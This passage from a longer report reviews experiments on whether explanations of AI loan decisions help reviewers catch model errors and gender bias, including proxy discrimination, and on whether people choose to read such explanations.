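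Participants couldn't look up the answer for the last two applicants and had to decide for themselves that the tree's reasoning was poor. The researchers had no repayment record either, and labelled a rejection as wrong if it contradicted their own prediction of whether the person would miss a payment. A participant could reasonably think that someone who has paid late and cleared only 2% of her debt is a bad risk at any income. The results for the fifth applicant therefore partly measure how many people agreed with the researchers.

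### Four ways to explain the same decision

Belton and colleagues assigned each participant at random to one of four kinds of message:

- The data list showed all six inputs available to the algorithm, with the applicant's value, the average for past applicants and the source of the information. It added that the algorithm did not always consider everything on the list.
- The feature explanation showed only the inputs that the tree used for this applicant. It labelled each by importance, such as "most important", and said whether it raised or lowered the chance of approval.
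- The combined explanation covered the same inputs as the feature explanation and added the averages and sources.
- The fourth message was the combined explanation plus the exact rule, for example that the lender rejects anyone with more than 0.5 collection accounts.

The group that saw the data list was the comparison group. Everyone could see the applicant's full profile, including income, but the lender's message to the other three groups didn't mention income.

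The feature explanation was identical for the third and fourth applicants. It listed one collection account as the most important information and showed that it had lowered the chance of approval. The entry was false in one case, while in the other it was true but the tree gave it too much weight. The explanation did not distinguish between these errors, and the false missed payments on the scorecard posed the same difficulty.

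### What people caught

The first column of figures shows how often the data-list group judged each decision correctly. The other columns show the difference from that group in percentage points.

| Decision | Data list | Feature explanation | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Right rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| False data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
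| Overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Telling people how the algorithm used its inputs made them worse at this task overall. It made no detectable difference when the decision was right, helped slightly when the error was a false entry, and made people considerably worse when the error was either kind of flawed logic.

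The gain of 2 points on false data understates how much the feature explanation helped, because nearly everyone objected to that decision. People who challenged a decision also chose a reason from a short list. Among those who challenged the third rejection, 69% of the data-list group correctly said that the lender had entered their information wrongly, compared with 80% of those with the feature explanation. Multiplying these shares by the challenge rates shows that about 64% of the data-list group and 76% of the feature-explanation group both objected and chose the correct reason. A lender can correct a false entry much faster when the complaint identifies it.

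By the same calculation, the harm looks worse for the fifth applicant. About 31% of the data-list group challenged the decision and said that the algorithm had ignored something important, compared with 14% to 17% in the other groups. For the fourth applicant, few people in any group picked the intended reason. Most of those who challenged that decision said that the algorithm had failed to consider relevant information, which also fairly describes the fault.

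### Why more explanation led to worse judgement

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern, though they did not design the experiment to test either. The first is that an error stands out more in a shorter list. For the third applicant, the feature explanation had one row and the data list had six, so the false entry was easier to see in the explanation. If this is right, the benefit could disappear with a model that uses dozens of inputs, because its feature explanation would be long too.

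The second reason is that explaining the algorithm's logic may lead people to check whether the lender followed it instead of whether it makes sense. A participant reads that the lender rejects anyone with a collection account, sees that the fourth applicant has one, and concludes that the decision was correct.

The best evidence for this second idea comes from comparing the last two groups, whose messages differed only in whether they included the rule. Adding the rule cut correct challenges from 71% to 59% for the fourth applicant and from 36% to 31% for the fifth. It didn't change how people judged the right decisions, so it didn't reduce mistaken challenges. Correct challenges to the false entry also fell by 2 points, perhaps because there was more to read.

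The comparison with the data list is harder to interpret because those messages differed in two ways. The feature explanation added information about importance but left out the inputs the tree hadn't used. The data list showed the fourth applicant's income of £180,000 next to an average of £43,166, along with a warning that the algorithm might have ignored some of the figures, which comes close to a hint. People with the feature explanation may have done worse because it left out the income, not because it described the tree's reasoning. An explanation that listed all six inputs and marked income as unused would separate the two possibilities, and it might work better than any of the four messages in the experiment.

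### Confidence and the share of wrong decisions

People who were told more about the algorithm were more likely to say that they had enough information (between 74% and 78%, compared with 62% in the data-list group). They were also more likely to feel confident about disagreeing with a decision (between 76% and 78%, compared with 72%). A lender that chose its explanation by asking customers whether they had enough information would have picked the one with the rule, which produced the worst judgements.

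The confidence question was how people would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone can honestly answer that they would speak up and still not notice that anything is wrong. The answers therefore don't prove that people overestimated their ability to find errors, although Belton and colleagues treat them roughly as if they do.

Three in five decisions were wrong, far more than a usable credit model would get wrong, and this affects the overall scores. Suppose the participants judged 1,000 decisions of which 50 were wrong, with the three errors equally common. The data-list group would catch about 37 of the 50, and the group with the rule about 31. Since both groups handled right decisions equally well, the 7-point gap in overall accuracy would shrink to about 0.6 points. Each group would also fail to accept up to about 48 of the 950 right decisions.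 These mistakes matter less here than they would for a loan officer, because a customer's challenge only leads to a review.

The experiment has other limits. The participants were members of the public, the tree was much simpler than most lenders' models, and all three errors were rejections, so the experiment didn't test whether people notice a loan that the lender should have refused. It also had no group without an explanation, because Belton and colleagues thought it pointless to ask people to judge a decision they knew nothing about. The experiment can therefore show how the four explanations rank, but not whether any of them is better than none.

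### Earlier evidence from house prices

The idea that extra detail can hide an error is older than the FCA's experiment. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some people saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. Everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

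The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practicing on ten apartments with the true prices shown, they estimated the prices of 12 more. The last two were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. On the two odd apartments, they were less likely to correct the model than people who saw only its prediction.

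The result was the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to the US median. In the third, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model's, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a short note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights had probably overwhelmed people, who then failed to notice the odd layout.

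The note drew attention to a strange fact without giving any information about how the model worked. The FCA's data list similarly drew attention to a very large income by putting it next to the average one. Pointing out what is unusual about a case may therefore be an easier alternative to explaining the model.

However, too much information can't fully explain the FCA's result. The feature explanation for the fourth applicant was shorter than the data list, and people still did worse with it.

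### Explanations compared with a bare recommendation

Testing whether an explanation is better than none requires a group that sees only the model's recommendation. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) included such a group in a small pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 121 people to decide on 12 loans from Lending Club, a US platform where individuals lent money to each other. Participants saw six facts about each loan, including the borrower's income, credit score and interest rate. The AI gave a wrong recommendation on four loans, twice in favour of lending and twice against.

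One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw scores for how important each input was in the model. A third saw predicted outcomes, which were the model's estimates of the profit or loss from lending and from not lending. People followed the wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% with the importance scores and 70.9% with predicted outcomes.

The importance scores had little chance of helping because they were a global explanation, the same for every loan, and couldn't show what had gone wrong with a particular one. Predicted outcomes are an odd kind of explanation because they mostly repeat the recommendation in dollars, and when the model misjudges a borrower, the dollar figure is likely to be wrong in the same direction. Each group had around 40 people, who each saw four wrong recommendations, so the half-point difference between the first two groups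 amounts to about one decision. The 9-point increase with predicted outcomes amounts to about 14 decisions, which is only suggestive.

A larger experiment found a much stronger effect. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, gave 306 people ten loan applications from a public dataset and an AI that was right on seven of them. Participants first decided each case alone and named the three facts that had mattered most to them. They then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers assigned them to one of five groups:

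- The control group got the recommendation with no explanation.
- The dashboard group could switch between five explanations, including a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a tool for testing changes to the application.
- The chat group got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot.
- A second chat group used a version that also compared the AI's reasons with the participant's own.
- The last group could type any question to an assistant running on GPT-4, which chose an explanation and described the result in words.

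| | Control | Dashboard | Chat | Chat with comparison | GPT-4 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

The last two rows separate good reliance on the AI from bad. People given any of the explanations took more of the AI's good advice, but they also gave up far more of their own correct decisions when it was wrong. Only the scripted chat produced a statistically significant increase in good advice taken over the control group. These effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group reached the AI's own accuracy of 70%.

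When the advice was wrong, people in the control group kept their own decision more than half the time, compared with about one time in nine for people with the GPT-4 assistant. The GPT-4 group also took the longest, averaging 62 minutes against the control group's 22. The facts its members named as important matched the SHAP ranking less well than in the other groups with explanations, so the most flexible explanation left people with the poorest understanding of what drove the credit model. He et al. added this group after registering their study plan. GPT-4 is also well behind current models, and a newer assistant might describe the credit model more accurately but might also be more persuasive.

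He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. This would fit the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. A simpler possibility is that five professional-looking explanations make an AI seem competent, whatever they contain. The paper's abstract reports that chat improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant.

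### Which type of explanation works best

He and colleagues offered their explanations as a bundle, which leaves open whether some types are better than others. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested them one at a time with 288 people and loans from the same public dataset. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, how confident it was in this case and its general accuracy of 83%. The remaining four groups saw all that and one explanation each:

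- Examples, which were the three most similar past applicants and the AI's predictions for them.
- A SHAP chart.
- An if-then rule that nearly always led to the AI's prediction.
- Three counterfactuals.

Participants practised on eight loans, seeing the right answer after each, and then decided eight more with a small bonus for every correct decision. The AI was wrong on three of the second eight. Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but it didn't, and none of the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

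Cau and Spano nevertheless report in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy. Counterfactuals came closest to a significant effect, with a p-value of .0149, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1.5% of the time. But the result did not meet the stricter limit of .01 that Cau and Spano had set to avoid false alarms, since they were testing several hypotheses.

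A follow-up analysis, outside the study's main hypotheses, found nearly all of the benefit in cases where the AI was wrong. Counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision in those cases and made practically no difference when the AI was right. This pattern amounts to selective override, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The baseline was the group without any AI, so the result does not show that people did better with counterfactuals than with the AI's recommendation alone.

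If the effect is real, it may be because a counterfactual shows the AI's behavior in a way that a person can judge. For example, it might show that the AI would have approved a loan if the applicant had lived in a different area, with everything else the same. A reader might find that silly and discount the recommendation. A SHAP bar for the area gives the reader less to object to. However, people rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP chart. As in the FCA's experiment, the explanation that people found most comfortable did not have the best results.

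The AI's stated confidence had a much larger effect than any explanation. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people would follow a prediction. About 90% of participants made the right decision on a loan where the AI was confident and correct, but only about 15% did on another where it was confident and wrong. Across all eight loans, participants were right about 52% of the time, below the AI's 62.5% on the same cases.

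This poor result is partly due to how Cau and Spano chose the loans. The AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence predictions but on three of the four low-confidence ones, so people who relied on its confidence made more mistakes than they should have. Its stated accuracy was 83%, but it was right on only five of these eight loans. If a lender's model reports its confidence accurately, relying on that confidence should help reviewers. The experiment does show that people readily follow a confidence figure, which may have limited how much the explanations could change their minds.

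Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, not how good they are at it. They expected high scorers to make better use of explanations, but found that high and low scorers did not differ in accuracy or in how hard the tasks felt. Both groups said they relied first on the loan's details, then on the explanation, and last on the AI's prediction and confidence. These reports are hard to reconcile with the strong influence of the confidence figure.

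### What practitioners say they want

Financial firms often choose explanations by asking staff which ones they like. Maathuis (2026), in *Designing effective explainable AI*, reports a careful version of this in a Dutch research project. Three underwriters from a business lender and three consultants from an insurer compared about 20 explanation designs in pairs and rated them on qualities such as clarity and usefulness. Four other specialists, including a compliance officer and a developer, then divided an imaginary 100 dollars among the designs.

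The underwriters and consultants tended to prefer short visual explanations, such as a few decision rules or a risk score plotted beside similar cases, while the specialists often preferred complete and technical ones. People within each trade also disagreed: one underwriter ranked last a feature-importance design that another ranked second. With so few participants, the rankings are weak evidence of what practitioners in general prefer.

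Nobody in the study made a loan decision, so it did not test whether the designs help people catch errors. Seven experts from universities and industry scored possible requirements for an explanation from zero to two. Reducing overreliance scored 1.5, and increasing users' confidence in their decisions scored 1.3. These two aims conflicted in the FCA's experiment, where people with the feature explanation felt more confident and accepted more of the flawed rejections. The underwriters gave the designs a higher average rating for trustworthiness (3.9 out of 5) than for usefulness (3.4), and people are likely to rely too much on a design that they trust more than they can use.

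### Where the results conflict

| Experiment | Wrong recommendations | Comparison group | Effect of explanations on following wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belton and colleagues | 3 of 5 | List of available data | Slightly less with false data, more with flawed logic |
| He and colleagues | 3 of 10 | Recommendation alone | Much more |
| Cau and Spano | 3 of 8 | No AI | Possibly less with counterfactuals, otherwise unclear |
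| Jakubik and colleagues | 4 of 12 | Recommendation alone | More with predicted outcomes, the same with importance scores |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2 of 12 | Prediction without weights | More, except when a note flagged the odd case |

In most of the experiments, explanations didn't make people more accurate. Results were mixed on whether explanations make people follow bad advice. Cau and Spano's review of earlier work finds similarly mixed results in other tasks. In one experiment on predicting people's incomes, examples of similar people improved accuracy when the AI was right, and feature explanations seemed to increase overreliance when it was wrong. In another, on stock trading, it was the examples that misled people.

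The difference may come partly from how much explanation each study gave. Jakubik and colleagues showed one fixed chart that participants could ignore, and it had no effect. The study by He and colleagues offered five kinds of explanation, and participants using the scripted chat had to view at least two before moving on. This probably made the AI harder to dismiss. It would also explain why overreliance was worst with the assistant that produced the most fluent text.

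The timing of the AI's advice is a less convincing answer. In the house-price experiments, people corrected more of the model's mistakes when they had first made their own estimate. In the loan study by He and colleagues, people also decided first, but overreliance still rose sharply. The difference may be that the mistakes were easier to see in the house-price experiments. An apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms looks wrong to anyone who thinks about it, so an independent first look helps. The wrong loan recommendations probably had no such obvious sign of error, and participants who were unsure of their own guess had little reason to stick with it.

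Cau and Spano's participants also had little experience of loan approval, rating it at 1.8 out of 5 on average. Such people might sensibly defer to an AI that knows more. The loan results also fit the pattern that Fok and Weld found across earlier experiments.

The FCA's false collection account was the only error in these experiments where participants clearly had a relevant fact that the model lacked. They knew from the profile that the account didn't exist. Guo and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out an explanation helping in that situation. The false account was also the only error that a feature explanation helped people find. One application is weak evidence, but it suggests that feature explanations may be more useful to reviewers who can check entries against bank statements or phone the applicant than to those who see only the file.

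## Online experiments on spotting discrimination

Discrimination is hard to see in a single file, unlike the false collection account in the FCA's experiment. When a biased model rejects a woman, she may look like any other weak applicant, and the reviewer has to work out that the model would have treated a similar man better.

Explanations might help reviewers notice bias, judge whether it is unfair, or make less biased decisions themselves, but studies often treat these as a single outcome. A reviewer might notice that a model gives women lower scores but not think this unfair, because she believes that women really do repay less often. One participant in an experiment on small loans, having learned that the AI was biased, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Whatever a reviewer thinks of the model, her own decisions can be more or less biased than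 the model's. A lender that surveys its reviewers about fairness learns what they notice and how they judge it, but only their decisions affect applicants.

### When reviewers already know about the bias

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers told participants that the AI was biased, so participants didn't have to notice the bias themselves. The European Commission's research service ran the experiment in 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, of whom 705 worked in banking and the rest in human resources.

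The bankers chose between real applicants, 528 members of the public who had earlier said how much they would repay if someone lent them 100 points and the points grew to 300. Each banker saw 12 pairs of applicants, picked one from each pair, and earned whatever one of the chosen applicants repaid. The profiles listed gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The human resources staff did a similar task in which they hired people to add up numbers.

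About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI, trained without data on gender or nationality. The last third had an AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. Both AIs came with LIME explanations, simplified into a grade for each characteristic, so a woman's profile might show two minus signs next to "Female". The researchers also warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

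The professionals nevertheless rated the biased AI as no less fair than the other, and they were just as likely to follow it. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when an AI strongly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

Their stated preferences may explain why the warning had so little effect. Before making any choices, only 17% said an applicant's gender was irrelevant to them, and 10% said the same of nationality. Someone who already thinks gender is relevant has little reason to object when an AI grades it. The bankers also had a financial reason to accept the biased AI, since following it would have earned them about 120 points on average, compared with 115 for the fair AI. They actually earned 110 and 107. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its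 norms.

The effects on decisions are less clear. Without an AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women over men. This preference shrank with either AI, and the biased AI also made them less likely to choose Italians. The team's 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the biased AI led the professionals to favour men over women. The longer report finds this reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female ones. These results combine lending and hiring decisions, and the bankers working without an AI showed no gender preference, so the findings may not apply well to lending.

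The Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt, because everyone who had an AI also had explanations.

The "fair" AI was fair only in the sense that it did not use gender or nationality. The researchers first tried to reduce its bias by reweighting the training data, but they couldn't protect both attributes at the same time, so they left both out. Income or education could still have acted as a proxy for either, and a reviewer would have found such a proxy much harder to recognise than a minus sign next to "Female".

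### Bias through gender and bias through college

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested that difference directly. They recruited 369 people in the US through a crowdsourcing website and analysed the answers of the 350 who passed their attention checks. Each participant read 20 loan applications, adapted from real ones on the lending website Prosper, and predicted whether each applicant would repay on time or late. The applications listed the loan's size and purpose and the applicant's occupation, employment status and home state. Each application also listed either the applicant's gender or the college they had attended, but not both.

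Prosper's data did not include gender, so the researchers assigned it, with two women repaying on time for every three who repaid late and the reverse ratio for men. They then assigned applicants to liberal arts colleges with similar national rankings, some of them women's colleges. They used two logistic regression AIs, one trained on gender and the other on college. The explanation was a bar chart showing how much each input on the page pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late".

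Participants judged ten applications, received information about the AI's bias, and then judged ten more. In each set of ten, the AI predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. Its approval rate was therefore 40% for women and 60% for men, a ratio of about 0.67. US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

The experiment had six groups of 45 to 69 people, three of which saw explanations throughout while the rest saw none. Between the two sets of applications, the researchers told everyone that the AI had approved women at only about 65% of the rate for men. Two of the four groups whose applications listed a college also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The other two got a general warning that an AI can discriminate through proxies, with an example about hiring, postcodes and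 race.

After each set, participants said on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the AI was fair across genders. A low rating normally requires someone to notice the bias and also object to it, so this question does not measure noticing alone. The researchers measured decisions separately, as the ratio of each participant's approval rate for women to their approval rate for men. The table shows the main effects, with asterisks marking those that were statistically significant.

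| Change | AI's input | Fairness rating | Approval ratio | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | Gender | −0.89* | −0.13* | −13 points* |
| Adding explanations | College | +0.11 | −0.10* | −7 points* |
| Disclosing the bias to people with explanations | Gender | −0.01 | +0.09 | +8 points* |
| Disclosing the bias to people with explanations | College | −0.43* | +0.10* | +7 points* |
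| Disclosing the bias and the college chart to people with explanations | College | −0.66* | +0.16* | +10 points* |

When the AI used gender, explanations made people rate it as much less fair, but they also made people approve fewer women. A fall of 13 percentage points across five women is equivalent to two in every three participants rejecting one more woman. When the AI used college, explanations did not significantly change the fairness rating but still reduced approvals of women. Approvals of men did not change significantly in either case. Participants' decisions were still more equal than the AI's predictions in every condition, so the explanations moved people only part of the way towards the AI's bias.

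Goyal and colleagues suggest that people may object to an AI's bias and still follow the AI more closely because explanations help them rationalise a prediction instead of challenging it. The arithmetic may also have been difficult. Many participants who saw the gender bar wrote that they had tried to ignore it, but to do this properly they had to add up the other bars again without it. One participant agreed that a woman would repay late because she seemed to have "more negatives than positives", but the positives would have outweighed the negatives without the gender bar.

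### Why the proxy was hard to see

Suppose the longest negative bar is labelled "University: Bryn Mawr College". The bar is faithful, because the model does lower its estimate for people who went there. To recognise this as gender bias, a reader has to know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college. She also has to compare several applicants, because only then can she see that other women's colleges have negative bars and mixed colleges don't. A bar labelled "Gender: Female" requires neither step. As in the copied-input example, the attribution correctly gives all the credit to the input that the model uses, but it doesn't show that input's connection with gender.

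Participants tended to read the college bar in the explanation as a judgment of the school's quality, which gave them a seemingly legitimate reason to agree with the model's bias. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", and others described mixed colleges as good ones, although the researchers had picked colleges with similar rankings. People without explanations relied more on their own impressions of a college, which sometimes went against the model's bias.

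Disclosing the bias did not always solve this. One participant had learned that the AI was biased but had not seen the college chart. This participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but couldn't work out how to detect it from the bars.

This proxy was also easier to spot than what a lender might face. It was a single input, college, whose association with gender scored at least 0.417 on a scale from 0 to 1, while no other category scored above 0.082. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on detecting proxies in lending data, separates simple proxies like this one from complex proxies, in which several inputs are linked to a protected characteristic only in combination. A complex proxy could be spread over several short bars, none of which would look suspicious even to someone who knew what each input meant.

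### What disclosure added

Once people with explanations learned about the bias, they approved more women. In the college groups, the approval ratio rose by 0.10 with the general warning and by 0.16 with the college chart. People without explanations did not make significantly more equal decisions after the same disclosures, although the college chart made them rate the AI as less fair. Their decisions may have changed so little because they had no bars showing which predictions the college had affected.

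This result is weaker evidence for combining explanations with disclosure than it seems, because disclosure mostly reversed the inequality that explanations had added to people's decisions. Goyal and colleagues found that the approval ratio was only 0.03 higher among people who had both explanations and full disclosure than among people who had neither, and the difference was not significant.

Some of the improvement may not have come from the disclosure. Every group received one, so there was no comparison group that did the second set without it. The survey after the first set also asked everyone whether the AI was fair across genders, which could have made them think about gender for the first time.

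However, the researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the AI. After the full disclosure, many participants acknowledged the bias in their comments on women the AI had marked as late, but then answered "neutral" or agreed with the AI. Someone who refused to endorse a biased rejection could therefore be counted as accepting it, so the study may understate how much people resisted.

### Accuracy against biased outcomes

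Explanations also raised accuracy, by 4 percentage points when the AI used gender and 2 points when it used college. Disclosing the bias to people who saw explanations lowered accuracy slightly in the college groups. These figures depend on how the researchers defined a correct answer, so they don't on their own show that fairness lowers accuracy.

They had invented each applicant's gender or college, so they could not simply look up whether that person had repaid. They estimated the probability instead, using

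P(repays | details, gender) ∝ P(repays | details) × P(repays | gender) / P(repays)

where "details" means the rest of the application. Take a man and a woman with identical applications that give each of them an even chance of repaying on time, and suppose that half of all applicants do. Because the researchers had set the rates at 40% for women and 60% for men, the woman's estimated chance becomes 40% and the man's 60%. A participant who approves both is right half the time on average. One who approves the man and rejects the woman is right 60% of the time.

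Following the bias therefore improved the accuracy score by design. Goyal and colleagues meant the skewed outcomes to represent biased historical data, in which case agreeing with the AI repeats past discrimination. A sceptic could reply that women in this dataset really were riskier, and that participants who followed the AI made no mistake. The accuracy figures can't settle this disagreement, so they shouldn't be read as evidence that explanations helped people judge borrowers.

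### A small experiment with a more hopeful pattern

An older experiment offers weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. In *Explainable Agents for Less Bias in Human-Agent Decision Making*, Malhi, Knapic and Främling (2020) invented 10,000 loan applications and decided most of them with simple financial rules, such as rejecting anyone with a low income who wanted a large loan. They then added a rule that rejected women, and people who gave their gender as "other", 80% of the time regardless of their finances. A model trained on these decisions made recommendations on 15 new applications, and four of those recommendations were biased.

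The 65 participants were mostly people from the researchers' university environment with technical degrees. They approved or rejected each application, and the researchers did not mention the bias until the end. The table shows how often people overrode the two kinds of recommendation.

| | No explanation (20 people) | LIME (25 people) | SHAP (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased recommendations overridden | 60% | 63% | 71% |
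| Unbiased recommendations overridden | 37% | 32% | 28% |

People with SHAP explanations overruled more of the biased recommendations and fewer of the others, which is the pattern we would expect from selective override. But none of the differences was statistically significant. On average, people with SHAP explanations overruled 0.45 more of the four biased recommendations than people with no explanation. If explanations had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. If the true effect were this size, the study would have needed roughly 85 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. It is too small to show whether explanations help.

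The groups differed in background, too. Seven of the 20 people without explanations had no scientific or technical training, compared with one of the 25 in the LIME group and two of the 20 in the SHAP group. Malhi and colleagues found no significant link between background and correct decisions, but with groups this small they could easily have missed one.

The experiment also didn't test whether people had noticed the bias. A participant could correct a biased rejection without thinking about gender, just by judging that the applicant deserved a loan. Even without explanations, participants overruled 60% of the biased recommendations, perhaps because the applicants' finances looked sound. In all three groups, people generally named gender as the least important factor in their decisions.

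If the trend is real, the type of bias could explain why it differs from the result in Goyal and colleagues' gender groups. Malhi and colleagues' extra rule rejected women with good finances, so a participant who discounted gender would often find nothing else wrong with the application. In the Prosper experiment, gender decided cases that were already uncertain, so a participant who discounted it still had to guess.

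### Reacting to the words on the screen

An experiment outside lending helps explain why people's sense of unfairness is a poor guide to individual cases. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked people to identify someone's occupation from a short biography, with recommendations from an AI. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words in the biography that were plainly about gender, while others saw explanations that highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job.

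People who saw gendered words highlighted thought the AI was less fair and overrode it more often, but were no better at telling its correct recommendations from its wrong ones. Goyal and colleagues note in their review of this work that people also overrode the AI when doing so made the outcome less fair, so even an override made out of concern for fairness can backfire. When the highlighted words looked relevant, people were more inclined to follow the AI, including when it made a mistake that fitted a gender stereotype.

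People were reacting to whether the explanation mentioned a sensitive attribute, which doesn't necessarily show whether the prediction was wrong or unfair. A credit model could give gender a small weight and still be right about a particular applicant, while another model could wrongly reject her because of her college. A reviewer who reacts to the mention of sensitive attributes would object to the first decision and accept the second.

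### Direct use and proxies

The best argument for explanations is that they expose direct use of a protected characteristic. The fairness rating fell by 0.89 points, a large effect on a five-point scale, before the researchers had told participants anything about bias. But direct use is rare in a compliant model, and a lender can find it much more easily by reading the list of the model's inputs.

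The evidence for explanations is worse for proxies. Explaining the college model did not make people significantly more confident that it was fair, but it did make the model seem more predictable, by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, and it led people to approve fewer women. People who trusted AI more to begin with were more likely to rate the college model as fair and tended to make less equal decisions.

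The harm from explanations might also continue after people stop seeing them. Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) studied bids in a rental housing market in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*. According to Goyal and colleagues, explanations in that study led people to make less fair decisions even after they no longer had the AI's predictions or explanations. If credit reviewers react in the same way, their decisions would remain less fair after a lender withdrew a biased model.

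A better explanation might identify the proxy. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes a method that uses background knowledge to identify which inputs act as unjustified proxies in a particular decision, and demonstrates it on examples from German credit data. This would give a reviewer roughly the information that the college chart gave participants, but specific to the case she is reviewing. The results with the college chart suggest that she would make more equal decisions than with an ordinary attribution, though perhaps not more equal than with no explanation.

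Someone must first tell reviewers that college is standing in for gender, and a lender that knows this could fix the model instead. Goyal and colleagues reply that this isn't always possible, for example when a company has only limited access to the model. That is a fair point about lenders that buy their scores from a vendor, but a reviewer still sees one application at a time and can't tell which of the rejected women the model would have approved as men. If she approves applicants because they are women, she is using gender herself. She could instead discount the college bar for every applicant, but that would amount to removing college from the model by hand, one application at a time.

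## Whether decision-makers look at explanations and what they learn from them

Most of the experiments on errors and discrimination showed participants the explanation whether or not they wanted it. At work, a reviewer may have to click to open it, and she can ignore it even if it is already displayed. If she reads it, she may form new beliefs that the lender didn't intend, for example about which borrowers repay.

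### Asking for the prediction and skipping the explanation

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether people would look at an explanation if they had the choice. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes the task. The 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000 from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. They saw each borrower's income, race, gender and family size. For each pair, an AI estimated one borrower's chance of default at below 10% (low risk) and the other's at above 90% (high risk). Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both.

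The loans were real, and the lender would act on the answers of participants whom Chan selected at random. In the study plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), several features vary at random between participants:

- Pay was either a fixed bonus or a bonus that depended on repayment. A summary by the research library Altiorem, *Preference for explainable AI*, gives the amounts as $0.50 and $1.00.
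- Some participants always saw an explanation, some never did, and the rest could choose. Some of those with a choice got a hint that the AI might use financial factors, and others got a hint that it might use demographics.
- The explanation was either a vague description of how the AI worked or the same description with SHAP values for the high-risk borrower. The SHAP values covered either finances alone or finances, race and gender.

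A smaller group also chose whether to see the AI's risk prediction. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the prediction and less likely to ask for the explanation. When the experiment drew attention to fairness, these participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. Altiorem reports a gap of 8.8 points.

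Chan tested whether these people simply disliked extra reading. For some participants, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even, and the gap almost vanished. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. Chan calls the behaviour willful ignorance. Participants who don't know that the AI marked a borrower down for her race can follow its advice, protect their bonuses and feel that they have done nothing wrong.

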